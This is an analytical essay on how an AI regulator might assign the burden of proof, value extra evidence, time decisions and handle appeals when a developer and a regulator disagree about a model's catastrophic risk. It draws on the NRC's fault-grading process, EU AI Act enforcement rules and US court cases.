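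Suppose there are four equally common kinds of developer, whose private tests put the risk at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.6 in 10,000. The average is 0.9, just below the threshold. If the regulator assumed the average risk for developers that didn't disclose their results, it would approve all four, including the one whose model is far too risky. If it refused those developers instead, the three with safe models would show their results to win approval, and the regulator would refuse only the fourth. At the costs used earlier, this would raise the average net benefit per developer from $0.1 billion to $0.5 billion.

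In Milgrom's model, a salesman sells more the better his product looks, so the one with the best news always gains by revealing it. Buyers then think less of products whose salesmen stay silent, which leads the others to reveal their news too. But a developer seeking approval gains nothing by beating the threshold by a wide margin, so if the regulator approves silent developers, even the safest can stay silent. The regulator therefore has to commit in advance to refusing silent developers, which it does by putting the burden of proof on them.

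This doesn't work as well when a silent developer might have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) explains that managers with bad enough news can withhold it when investors give silent managers the benefit of the doubt. Suppose only 10% of developers have run the tests, and those with good results disclose them. The average risk among the silent developers is then about 0.95 in 10,000, so a regulator that went by the average would approve them all, including those hiding a result of 2.6 in 10,000. The regulator can prevent this by making every developer run the tests, which is a good reason to impose a duty to produce evidence as well as a duty to persuade. If the regulator had the burden of proof and no power to require tests, a developer might be better off not running them.

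The argument also assumes that the developer can't lie. A regulator can check test transcripts, but a risk figure of 1 in 100,000 is a judgement that nobody can verify directly. A sceptical regulator should therefore treat a developer that hands over only the figure almost as if it had disclosed nothing.

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that scepticism works best when the decision-maker knows which facts to ask about. A less informed one can still decide well if parties with opposing interests compete to inform it. An AI regulator may not know which tests a developer could have run, so it would probably benefit from giving a well-informed critic access to the same evidence.

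### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

A developer might object that nobody could meet this burden. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

For a yearly risk, each trial is one model in use for one year, so the developer would need 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Testers could send a model 30,000 dangerous prompts in an afternoon, but that would not measure the yearly risk. The prompts would not be representative, because attackers search for whatever works, and they would not be independent trials, because similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

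Proving the opposite is no easier for the regulator. If the risk were 5 in 10,000 a year, one catastrophe would happen every 2,000 model-years on average. Whichever side has to supply this kind of statistical proof will lose, so a law that requires it from one side decides every case in advance.

Medicines regulators don't require companies to prove that a drug is completely safe. If a company tests a drug on 3,000 patients and none of them has a particular side effect, it has shown with 95% confidence only that the side effect occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. Regulators approve drugs on evidence like this and keep watching for rarer harms after release. That approach is harder to justify for an AI system if the rare harm is a million deaths.

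Engineers often break a rare failure into more common ones that they can test. Suppose one serious attacker a year would have to get past three safeguards. If each safeguard fails less than 1 time in 22, and they fail independently, the attacker succeeds less than 1 time in 10,000. About 65 trials without a failure would establish, at 95% confidence, that one safeguard's failure rate is below 1 in 22, so the developer would need only about 200 trials for all three. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single technique defeats all three, the risk is at least ten times the threshold, however well each safeguard did in its own tests. Much of the developer's case would therefore have to be an argument that the safeguards don't share a weakness.

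In law, proof means evidence that meets a standard, and a safety case can combine tests with reasoning. But even advocates of safety cases concede that the evidence may not be available. Miotti and Wasil write that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", and Buhl and colleagues say the same about future systems with more dangerous capabilities. The easiest argument for safety has been that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that argument gets weaker as models improve. For the most capable models, a strict burden on the developer could amount to a ban until safety research catches up. Miotti and Wasil accept that consequence, since they would stop any dangerous project whose developer can't show that it is safe.

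A regulator that doesn't want a ban can share the burden of proof with the developer. Once the developer has made a reasonable case on every listed route to harm, the regulator would have to identify a specific flaw, and the developer would have to answer it. For example, if the regulator objected that users might defeat the filters, the developer would have to answer only that objection, which is easier than proving that nothing can go wrong.

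### Which developers give up

The burden of proof also affects which models developers build and submit. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the right standard depends on how much harmful activity it deters and how much harmless activity it discourages. The right standard may therefore have little to do with whether a claim is more likely than not to be true.

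Suppose the evidence for a release costs $30 million and an approved model would earn its developer $100 million. A developer with a safe model that expects an 80% chance of approval would gain $50 million on average by applying. A developer with a risky model that expects a 20% chance would lose $10 million on average, so it doesn't apply. The cost of proof thus screens out a risky model before the regulator reviews it. But it also deters a smaller firm with an equally safe model that would earn only $30 million, because the firm would lose $6 million on average by applying.

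Large firms have a further advantage because they can reuse staff, tests and arguments across several models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that developers will compete to produce better safety cases. They may, but the largest developers would start well ahead.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that does costly research to persuade a regulator, and its main application is drug approval. It finds that when research is expensive enough, society can be better off if the firm has more authority over the decision. That seems unlikely to apply to frontier AI models if the evidence costs tens of millions of dollars and wrongly clearing a model costs billions. It could well apply to a small model that few people could misuse. The EU's computing threshold has roughly this effect, since a provider whose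 model falls below it doesn't have to prove that the model poses no systemic risk unless the Commission designates it.

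## When should the regulator ask for more evidence first?

A regulator that finds a developer's case incomplete can postpone its decision and ask for more evidence. Whether it should do so depends on the value of information, which is the expected loss that the evidence would avoid, before subtracting the cost of getting it.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's true risk is above the threshold. Wrongly refusing the model for a year would cause society a loss of 1 unit, and wrongly allowing it would cause a loss of 10. Allowing the release therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so without further evidence the regulator should refuse.

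Now suppose testers can run a test that is right 90% of the time, both for models above the threshold and for models below it. If the regulator follows the result, there are four possible outcomes.

| True risk | Test result | Probability | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | Above | 18% | Refuse | 0 |
| Above threshold | Below | 2% | Allow | 10 |
| Below threshold | Above | 8% | Refuse | 1 |
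| Below threshold | Below | 72% | Allow | 0 |

The expected loss falls to 0.02 × 10 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.28. That is 0.52 less than the expected loss from refusing now, so the regulator should accept up to 0.52 in delay and expense to get the result.

### When no test is worth waiting for

A perfect test would remove the expected loss of 0.8, so no test is worth running if it would cause a larger loss than that. Many tests that would cause a smaller loss aren't worth running either, because neither result would change the decision. With the losses assumed here, the regulator should allow the release only if the chance of being over the threshold is below 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. A pass on the 90% test lowers the chance from 20% to 2.7%, which is low enough to allow the release. A pass on a test that is right only 70% of the time lowers it to 9.7%, so the regulator would refuse whatever the result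 and may as well refuse today.

Whether a test is worth asking for depends as much on the regulator's starting risk estimate as on the test's quality. The 90% test can change the decision only if that estimate is between about 1% and 47%. Below that range, the regulator would allow the release even after a fail, and above it, the regulator would refuse even after a pass.

A second test is worth less than the first. If it is independent, it would save a further 0.15 after a pass but nothing after a fail, because a pass would then only bring the chance back to 20%. A developer whose model fails will still want to try again. A model over the threshold has a 10% chance of passing each time, so it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The regulator should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count the failures as well as the passes.

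### Naming the evidence that would change the decision

In the running example, the regulator's figure of 5 in 10,000 came from a 10% chance that users would defeat the model's filters. The figure would fall below the threshold only if that chance were below about 1.8%.

The regulator can work out what evidence would be enough to allow the release. If testers have at least an 84% chance of finding a working attack on the filters when one exists, and they find none, the chance that the filters can be defeated falls below 1.8%. In its letter, the regulator can ask the developer to commission an exercise at least that thorough and say that the release will go ahead if the testers find nothing.

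An exercise that barely met this standard would be worth almost nothing, because the risk after a clean result would still be right at the threshold. If the testers would find a working attack 95% of the time, the exercise would be worth about $0.57 billion. Any plausible testing bill would be far smaller, so the main drawback is delay. The hard part is knowing how good the testers are. One way to measure this is to plant known weaknesses in a copy of the filters and count how many the testers find.

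Other tests wouldn't settle this disagreement, however well they were run. If both parties agree about what the model could do without its filters, for example, a more accurate test of its biology skills won't help. A vague request for "further evidence of safety" won't help either, because the developer can answer with whatever it already has and the regulator can always say it wanted something else. If no feasible test could bring the estimated chance of defeat below 1.8%, the regulator should refuse now and let the developer change the product.

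### Who gains while the test runs

The interim position, meaning what the developer may do while the dispute continues, can matter more than the test. The next table shows the expected cost of waiting for the 90% test and then following the result. It returns to the simple case, with a 20% chance of being over the threshold, and assumes that costs build up evenly over the year.

| Time until the result | Model blocked meanwhile | Model on sale meanwhile |
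|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 months | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 6 months | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Refusing the model for the whole year gives a loss of 0.80. Leaving aside the price of the test, waiting with the model blocked is never worse than that, because the model would have been off the market anyway. If the model stays on sale during the wait, waiting more than about three and a half months is worse than refusing at once. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed would have fitted within that limit with only about four weeks to spare.

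While it waits for more evidence, the regulator should therefore usually do what it would do if no more were coming. The main exception is a model that businesses already depend on, since withdrawing it for three months could do more harm than holding back a new one for the same time.

A developer with a model on sale earns money while the dispute lasts, so it gains by sending documents late or by offering one more study just as the regulator is about to decide. In the running example, if the regulator's figure is right, each month on sale costs society an expected $0.33 billion or so.

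Blocking the model until the evidence arrives encourages the developer to work quickly, but it removes the regulator's reason to decide quickly. The regulator can then keep the model blocked indefinitely by asking more questions, without formally refusing it, which leaves the developer with no decision to contest. If the developer's estimate is right, this delay costs society $75 million a month.

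A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when it passes. An application used to be approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline, so a company could benefit from an overworked reviewer. Now the company has to keep waiting, and a reviewer who is afraid of making a mistake can do nothing. A better rule would require the regulator to decide by the deadline on whatever evidence exists.

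The law could also set consequences for delays by either side. The model could stay blocked until the developer submitted the requested documents, and the case could pass to a more senior official if the regulator missed its deadline. Automatic approval would be a poor penalty for a slow regulator, because the public would bear the risk.

### Limited release while data accumulate

A regulator can also allow a partial release. In 2009, the economist Charles Manski proposed that the FDA let companies sell a limited quantity of a new drug while its trials continued. The licence would expire, and the agency would adjust the quantity as results arrived.

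Manski chose the quantity by minimax regret. In the running example, let f be the share of a full release that the regulator allows. If the developer's figure is right, the regret is (1 − f) × $0.9 billion. If the regulator's figure is right, it is f × $4 billion. The two are equal when

f = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4) ≈ 18%

The largest regret is then about $0.73 billion, compared with $0.9 billion for refusing outright and $4 billion for a full release.

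A regulator that trusted its probabilities would have no reason to choose an 18% release. Expected cost changes linearly with the share released, so either a full release or a refusal is at least as good. A partial release makes sense only if the regulator doesn't trust its probabilities or will learn something from the release.

A few months of use by a small group would show the regulator how often people try to defeat the filters and how often they succeed, but it would provide almost no direct evidence about the chance of a million deaths.

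The calculation also assumes that releasing the system to 18% of customers brings 18% of the risk of a full release. That is reasonable for a drug, since a patient who doesn't take it can't suffer its side effects. But an attacker needs only one account on an AI system, and could steal that account. Limiting access to a random 18% of customers might therefore reduce the benefit far more than the risk.

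Choosing the customers carefully could do the reverse. Suppose vetted laboratories would account for 18% of the benefit but only 2% of the risk. Even on the regulator's figure, releasing to them alone would bring $0.18 billion in benefits against an expected loss of $0.1 billion, so both parties should support it. In general, a limited release is worthwhile here on the regulator's figure if its share of the risk is less than a fifth of its share of the benefit.

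A developer with a limited release is earning money again, so it has some reason to delay producing the data. Manski's expiry date deals with this, because the developer loses its licence if it misses the deadline. None of this works for a model that people can download, because the regulator can't limit who has it.

### How the US nuclear regulator grades a fault

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for asking for evidence and then deciding. It uses the procedure to grade faults at operating plants, such as a pump that failed because the owner maintained it badly. The NRC and the plant's owner each have a risk model of the plant, so the NRC often has two conflicting estimates of the risk.

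The main measure is how much the fault increased the yearly frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets four colour bands.

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
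| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

The limits are ten times stricter for large, early releases of radioactive material. Analysts also allow for how long the fault lasted. If a fault raised the yearly frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 25 in 100,000 but lasted only a month, the increase is 24 ÷ 12 = 2 in 100,000, which is rated Yellow.

Inspectors first use screening questions to pick out the faults that are clearly Green. The NRC's staff tested an early version of these questions on the significant events of 1996 to check that it wouldn't miss anything serious, and every event went forward for closer study, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020). An AI regulator could test a quick screen the same way, on past incidents.

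If a fault may be worse than Green, one risk analyst estimates the increase in risk and another reviews the assumptions. A panel of four managers then decides on a preliminary colour. The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) gives one vote each to the office responsible for the finding, the inspection programme, the technical division and the enforcement office. The vote needn't be unanimous, but all four must at least generally accept the result. If they can't agree, each writes a page stating their position and they meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still can't agree, more senior managers take over.

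When the staff lack information that could move the result across several bands, the panel calls the finding "greater than green" without choosing between White, Yellow and Red. The staff must then write to the owner and identify the information they need to grade it more precisely.

The owner has 10 days to say how it will respond and 40 days to respond, either in writing or at a conference. Most conferences are open to the public, but those about security are not. The NRC staff explain their assumptions, the owner explains where it disagrees, and the official in charge summarises the differences. Before the meeting ends, the staff leave the room to discuss whether they need anything else. Any new evidence must go on the official record, because the NRC limits informal contact at this stage to scheduling and clarification.

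An owner gains little by staying silent. If the preliminary colour is White, Yellow or Red, it normally becomes final and the owner gives up its right to appeal. If the finding is "greater than green", the panel meets again and picks a colour from the best available information. The NRC counts only relevant information that the staff can already obtain and use when they decide, so neither side can delay the decision by promising a study. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the fault.

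When the staff don't need more evidence, they can also save time by phoning the owner to say so and asking whether it wants to respond anyway. If it doesn't, they go straight to the final decision.

An AI regulator couldn't simply copy the timetable. The owner of a nuclear plant has to correct the fault whatever colour it gets, and has usually done so long before the dispute ends. The colour mostly determines how much extra inspection the plant receives, so the delay does the public little harm. But if an AI model is already on sale, the danger may continue until the dispute is settled. Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 were also less than 255 days apart, so a dispute about the first could easily have still been going when the second came out.

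The procedure also depends on inspectors finding faults, and they will soon have less time to look. In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Serious findings, those graded above Green, were already less common. King (2026) reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that inspectors have made about 70% fewer of them each year since 2015 than in 2000–2014. King attributes much of the fall to changes at plants that made equipment failures less dangerous, and some to changes in how the NRC grades security findings.

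### What the staff do when the models disagree

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) says staff should reasonably understand the main causes of a difference between two models "before choosing the most appropriate result". The NRC doesn't tell them to use the higher figure or an average. Its *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) records that a new edition was issued in April 2026.

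Under the 2021 edition, staff should also listen to the owner but not negotiate with it, because the decision belongs to staff alone. They don't need to prove their assumptions, but they have to justify any result above Green. If the risk could be either higher or lower than they estimate, they shouldn't lean towards caution just because they are uncertain. Nor should they exaggerate one part of the risk to make up for understating another.

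A regulator can also stop refining an estimate and decide. The NRC reminds staff that the purpose of an estimate is to work out what action to take, and reports that the effort spent on further reviews has often been out of proportion to the action that followed. The NRC is in effect weighing the value of more information, though it doesn't calculate it.

The NRC has its own model of each nuclear plant, built from industry-wide and plant-specific data, and has compared these models with the owners' models. Comparing them helps to catch mistakes, though it may also lead to correlated errors if the NRC adjusts its model to match an owner's. Both the models and the comparisons would be hard to reproduce for AI, where the regulator has no comparable model to start from.

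The NRC also tells inspectors not to ask an owner for any specific analysis. That may work in an industry where most of the relevant information already exists. In AI, perhaps nobody has run the test that would settle the dispute, so the regulator needs the power to order it.

The NRC accepts less uncertainty when it licenses a plant than when it grades a past fault, because a licensing decision can affect risk for as long as the plant exists. Clearing a new AI model is more like licensing. An AI regulator could closely follow the NRC's method for examining a disagreement, but it should be slower to decide in the developer's favour while important questions remain open.

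### The accident at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One while workers were moving a 525-ton stator, the stationary part of a generator. The accident killed one person and injured eight others.

Entergy, the plant's operator, hadn't load-tested the crane or properly reviewed its design. The stator fell more than 30 feet and cut off outside power to Unit 1 for six days. It also broke a water main, which flooded electrical equipment and disrupted power to Unit 2.

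Neither reactor's core suffered damage. To grade an accident, the NRC's analysts take it as given that it happened and estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. In the NRC's preliminary report, *Arkansas Nuclear One* (March 2014), they put this chance at 38 in 100,000 for Unit 1, which is Red, and 2.8 in 100,000 for Unit 2, which is Yellow. About 97% of the Unit 1 figure came from one scenario, in which the emergency diesel generators failed and nobody got them working again.

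Entergy had already complained that the NRC gave it no credit for some of its emergency equipment. The NRC accepted that some credit might be appropriate. It asked Entergy to come to a conference in May ready to discuss how much credit it should get, and to bring evidence about its procedures, its training and where it kept the equipment.

At the conference, Entergy argued that both findings should be White. It put the chance of core damage at 0.48 in 100,000 for Unit 1 and 0.18 in 100,000 for Unit 2. The two sides' figures for Unit 1 differed by a factor of about 79, more than the factor of fifty in the running example.

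The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014), its final decision from June, shows how the Unit 1 figure changed.

| What the NRC assumed about Unit 1 | Chance of core damage (in 100,000) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assumptions | 38 | Red |
| Water would cover the core for 115 hours, not 96 | 26 | Red |
| Workers would also have a 90% chance of restoring power in time | 6 | Yellow |

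The evidence about power made the larger difference. The NRC had assumed that restoring power would take six days, but Entergy showed that its staff had made a temporary connection in 4.4 days, or about 106 hours. That was too slow for the NRC's original limit of 96 hours but fast enough for the new limit of 115 hours.

Entergy put the chance of restoring power at 97%. The NRC chose 90%, because in a complete blackout fewer people would have been available, conditions would have been worse, and workers would have been improvising under stress. Further evidence on this disagreement would have had no value for the decision, because it couldn't have changed the colour rating. Even if all the remaining risk came from a failure to restore power, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 3% would have lowered the risk estimate only from 6 to 1.8 in 100,000, which is still Yellow.

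Another disagreement could have changed the risk estimate more. Entergy said that workers could also have powered a pump to add water to the reactor. The NRC gave no extra credit for this, because workers would again have had to run temporary cables from an outside power source. If the pump had been an independent backup with a 90% chance of working, it could have cut the risk by up to a factor of ten, to 0.6 in 100,000, which is White. When a developer lists several safeguards for an AI model, the regulator faces the same question of whether they share a weakness.

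For Unit 2, Entergy relied partly on a backup diesel generator. It argued that the operators there would have used the generator because they didn't know the accident had damaged its electrical connections. The NRC replied that the Unit 1 operators did know, and that the plant's procedures required the two teams to talk before starting the generator. Checking the connections would have taken too long in scenarios where core damage came within an hour. Even with credit for the generator in the slower, eight-hour scenarios, the figure would have fallen only from 2.8 to 1.2 in 100,000, so the finding stayed Yellow.

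The case also shows how the NRC's approach differs from a fixed formula. The next table applies the rules from earlier sections to the figures the two sides brought to the conference, with equal weights for the pools.

| Rule | Unit 1 (in 100,000) | Unit 2 (in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher figure | 38, Red | 2.8, Yellow |
| Linear pool | 19, Red | 1.5, Yellow |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.3, Yellow | 0.7, White |
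| NRC's final decision | 6, Yellow | 2.8, Yellow |

None of the three formulas gives the NRC's final colour for both units. The NRC moved its estimate a long way towards Entergy's on Unit 1, where Entergy had good new evidence, and hardly at all on Unit 2, where it didn't. Nobody can check whether the final figures were right, but readers of the decision can see which assumptions produced the figures and dispute them.

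The NRC took 449 days after the accident to issue its final decision, though only 91 of those days came after the preliminary decision, close to its goal of 90. It didn't adopt the 255-day goal until 2020.

### When there is no reliable figure

When the NRC's staff can't calculate a useful figure in a reasonable time, they follow its *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*. They start with a simple estimate based on reasonably cautious assumptions and use it to rule out colour ratings. If the finding could still be worse than Green, they list the gaps in their information and consider, among other things, how many layers of defence were left, how long the fault lasted and whether workers could have recovered from it.

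The NRC doesn't let decision-makers switch to this method on the grounds that a calculated result seems too high or too low. Otherwise, a manager who disliked a figure could replace it with a judgement.

AI regulators will often be in this position, but they could still make a cautious (high) estimate of the risk and a generous (low) one. If the cautious estimate is below the threshold, the regulator can allow the release, and if the generous one is above it, the regulator can refuse. The regulator needs more evidence only when the threshold lies between the two estimates.

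## What should a developer be able to appeal?

A developer can ask the regulator to reconsider a decision that went against it, take the case to an independent technical panel, or go to court. These reviews differ in whether they produce a new risk estimate and whether the decision stays in force during the review.

| Who reviews | Does the reviewer estimate the risk again? | Does the decision stay in force meanwhile? |
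|---|---|---|
| The same regulator | It can | Usually |
| An independent technical panel | Only if the law lets it replace the decision | It varies |
| A court | Rarely; it checks the law and the reasoning | Usually, unless the court suspends it |

Reconsideration by the regulator is a suitable form of appeal when a developer has new evidence. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must reconsider a rule if someone raises a central objection that they couldn't practicably have raised during the comment period. The rule stays in force in the meantime, though it can be paused for up to three months. The obvious weakness of reconsideration is that the regulator is checking its own work.

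Technical panels vary the most in their powers. The European Chemicals Agency has an appeal board with a technically qualified member, and the board can take any decision the agency could have taken. An appeal suspends the agency's decision, and since many of those decisions order a company to test a chemical, it can delay the test results. Other panels only give advice. For example, the EU AI Act's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a risk, but a developer can't appeal to it.

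Courts can suspend a decision while they hear a case. In 2024, one US appeals court gave the company Denka until 2026 to meet new limits on chloroprene, a chemical used to make rubber. The EPA had wanted an October deadline, and The Hill reported that a different appeals court had earlier sided with the agency. A refusal should normally stay in force during an appeal because, in the running example, society loses over four times as much from a month on sale if the regulator is right as it does from a month's delay if the developer is right.

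### What the EU lets a developer contest

The EU's detailed procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers evaluations of general-purpose models and the steps the European Commission must take before it fines a provider.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when documents aren't enough. The Commission must give its reasons for demanding access and set a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and any access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A provider can object that an outside expert isn't independent, and can ask for more time.

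If the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is enough time to point out a mistake or send existing test results, but probably not enough for a serious new study.

The provider can also see the documents in the Commission's file that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the other documents in full, but they can't show them to the provider's staff. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents. If the AI Office calculated a risk of 5 in 10,000 in an internal paper, the provider might not learn that the calculation assumed a 10% chance of users defeating the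 filters. A developer can't effectively dispute a risk figure without knowing the assumptions behind it, so a regulator should have to hand over the calculation.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look suggests that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation sets no time limit on these measures and no special procedure for contesting them. But EU law gives companies a general right to be heard before an adverse decision and a right to challenge it in court.

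A high risk estimate alone doesn't justify interim measures. In the running example, the Commission would also need evidence of an infringement, perhaps that the developer had assessed its filters inadequately. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) supported the power to impose interim measures in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, but wanted the Commission to be able to use it after proceedings open as well. The final regulation still allows interim measures only before proceedings open. After that, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

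The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the agreed measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. This lets the Commission revisit a decision that favored the developer, but no one else can start the review.

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, normally within two months. The decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. The AI Act lets the EU courts cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but on complex scientific questions they mostly look for manifest errors. Litigation also pauses the Commission's five-year limit for imposing fines, so a provider can't escape a fine by prolonging a case.

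In 1998, the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it might make human infections harder to treat. Its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban, but the court refused to suspend it and upheld it in 2002. The judges held that EU institutions may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. An AI regulator that rejects a developer's risk estimate could reasonably be held to the same standard.

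### What American courts check

A US federal court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must have considered the important evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision.

The best-known case about uncertain predictions concerned nuclear waste. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its licensing boards for power plants to assume that buried waste would release no radioactivity once its repository was sealed. The NRC admitted that water might get in, and the country had not yet chosen a site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the boards should be allowed to consider this uncertainty.

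In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption by eight votes to none, for three reasons. The NRC was using it for a limited purpose, it was one entry in a table that overstated other releases, and the agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". The argument about the table is the weakest, and the NRC's own rules for grading faults now forbid that kind of offsetting.

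Deference protected an optimistic assumption in that case. It would equally protect a regulator that cleared an AI model based on a low risk estimate, as long as the regulator explained its reasoning.

Until 2024, federal courts also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron*. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling left deference on facts and policy in place, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term.

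The distinction between law and fact could matter a great deal in a dispute over a risk figure. Suppose a statute lets the regulator refuse a model that poses an "unacceptable risk", and the developer argues that this term excludes harm by users who defeat the model's filters. A court would decide that legal question itself. In the running example, nearly all of the regulator's risk estimate of 5 in 10,000 comes from defeated filters. If the developer won, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 100,000 and the model would pass, even though nobody's view of the science had changed. Congress could prevent this by stating which routes to harm count, or by clearly leaving that choice to the regulator.

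The Supreme Court reaffirmed its deference to agencies on technical questions in May 2025, in a case about the environmental review of a proposed railway. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the Court gave agencies "substantial deference" over what such a review covers. The law firm Fredrikson takes this as a sign that the Court doesn't intend to extend *Loper Bright* to factual issues. For now, these cases are only a guide for AI, because California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws, and their courts would apply state rules.

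### Two values for ethylene oxide

Manufacturers use ethylene oxide, a gas, to make antifreeze and plastics and to sterilise medical equipment. In 2016, after 18 years of work, EPA concluded that the gas causes cancer at very low exposures. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024) reports EPA's estimate as a 1 in a million risk at 0.1 parts per trillion. Texas's environmental agency reached a very different answer. ECOS's *Texas Adjusts Exposure Limit for Medical Equipment Sterilizer Ethylene Oxide* reports that the state set a long-term screening level of 2.4 parts per billion.

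Those two concentrations differ by a factor of 24,000. A factor of ten comes from the choice of target, because Texas bases its levels on a risk of 1 in 100,000. For the same exposure, Texas estimated a cancer risk about 3,000 times lower than EPA's.

In 2020, EPA used its own value to tighten emission limits for certain chemical plants. It found that the people most exposed near the plants faced a lifetime cancer risk of 4 in 10,000, while it generally considers about 1 in 10,000 acceptable. Dividing the risk it found by 3,000 gives about 1 in 7.5 million, so the threshold lay between the two figures, as in the running example. With equal weights, a linear pool would have given 2 in 10,000, which is still too high, and a logarithmic pool would have given 0.07 in 10,000, which is acceptable.

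A chemical company and two trade associations asked EPA to use the Texas value. EPA reopened the question, took comments and kept its own figure in December 2022. The challengers then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for EPA in August 2024.

In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit went through the modelling step by step. EPA started with a large study of workers who sterilised equipment, which its outside science advisers agreed was the best data. EPA then fitted several curves relating exposure to cancer. It chose one that rose steeply at low exposures and more gently at higher ones, because that curve fitted the data well overall and best at the low exposures that a plant's neighbours would face. Texas had used a single shallow line. EPA said that this line didn't match the pattern in the data, and that one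 of Texas's own graphs implied a doubled cancer risk for someone with no extra exposure.

In what it called a reality check, Texas ran EPA's model on the workers in the study and found that it predicted significantly more deaths from lymphoid cancer than had occurred. EPA replied that workers tend to be healthier than the general public, and that Texas had allowed for a 15–16% difference when the data indicated 22–28%. The challengers didn't answer this point in their briefs, and the court accepted EPA's explanation.

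The court didn't decide which value was correct. It said that the Texas model "may have advantages" and that the court owed EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data. Texas supported the challengers, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Final Brief of Amicus Curiae in Supp. of Petitioners* (2024) called EPA's reliance on its own value arbitrary. The journalist Pamela King's *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown* (2024) reports that the challengers also argued that the end of *Chevron* strengthened their case. That argument didn't help them, because they were disputing EPA's evidence rather than its reading of the law.

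Texas later asked for an independent opinion on its assessment, which led to the National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025). The reviewers could examine the state's methods but had no power to change either agency's value.

EPA has since begun to change its position. In March 2026, it proposed repealing a 2024 rule for sterilisation plants and said that it should not have relied on the 2016 value in that rule, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026). EPA's *Proposed Reconsideration for 2024 Commercial Sterilizer Rule* cites legal and scientific concerns and the supply of medical equipment. The presidency had changed hands since the 2024 rule. Courts could well defer to EPA again if it explains the change properly, so a developer that loses an appeal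 may do better to wait for a friendlier regulator.

### What a nuclear plant's owner can't appeal

The NRC allows fewer objections. A plant's owner can appeal against a White, Yellow or Red finding, but the NRC (2024) considers the appeal only if it fits one of these grounds:

- the staff departed from their own guidance or didn't justify the result
- the staff overlooked real equipment or procedures that the owner had told them about
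- the owner has new information that it had already said was on its way

An owner can't appeal over the staff's choice of modelling assumptions, provided that the staff explained why they rejected its view.

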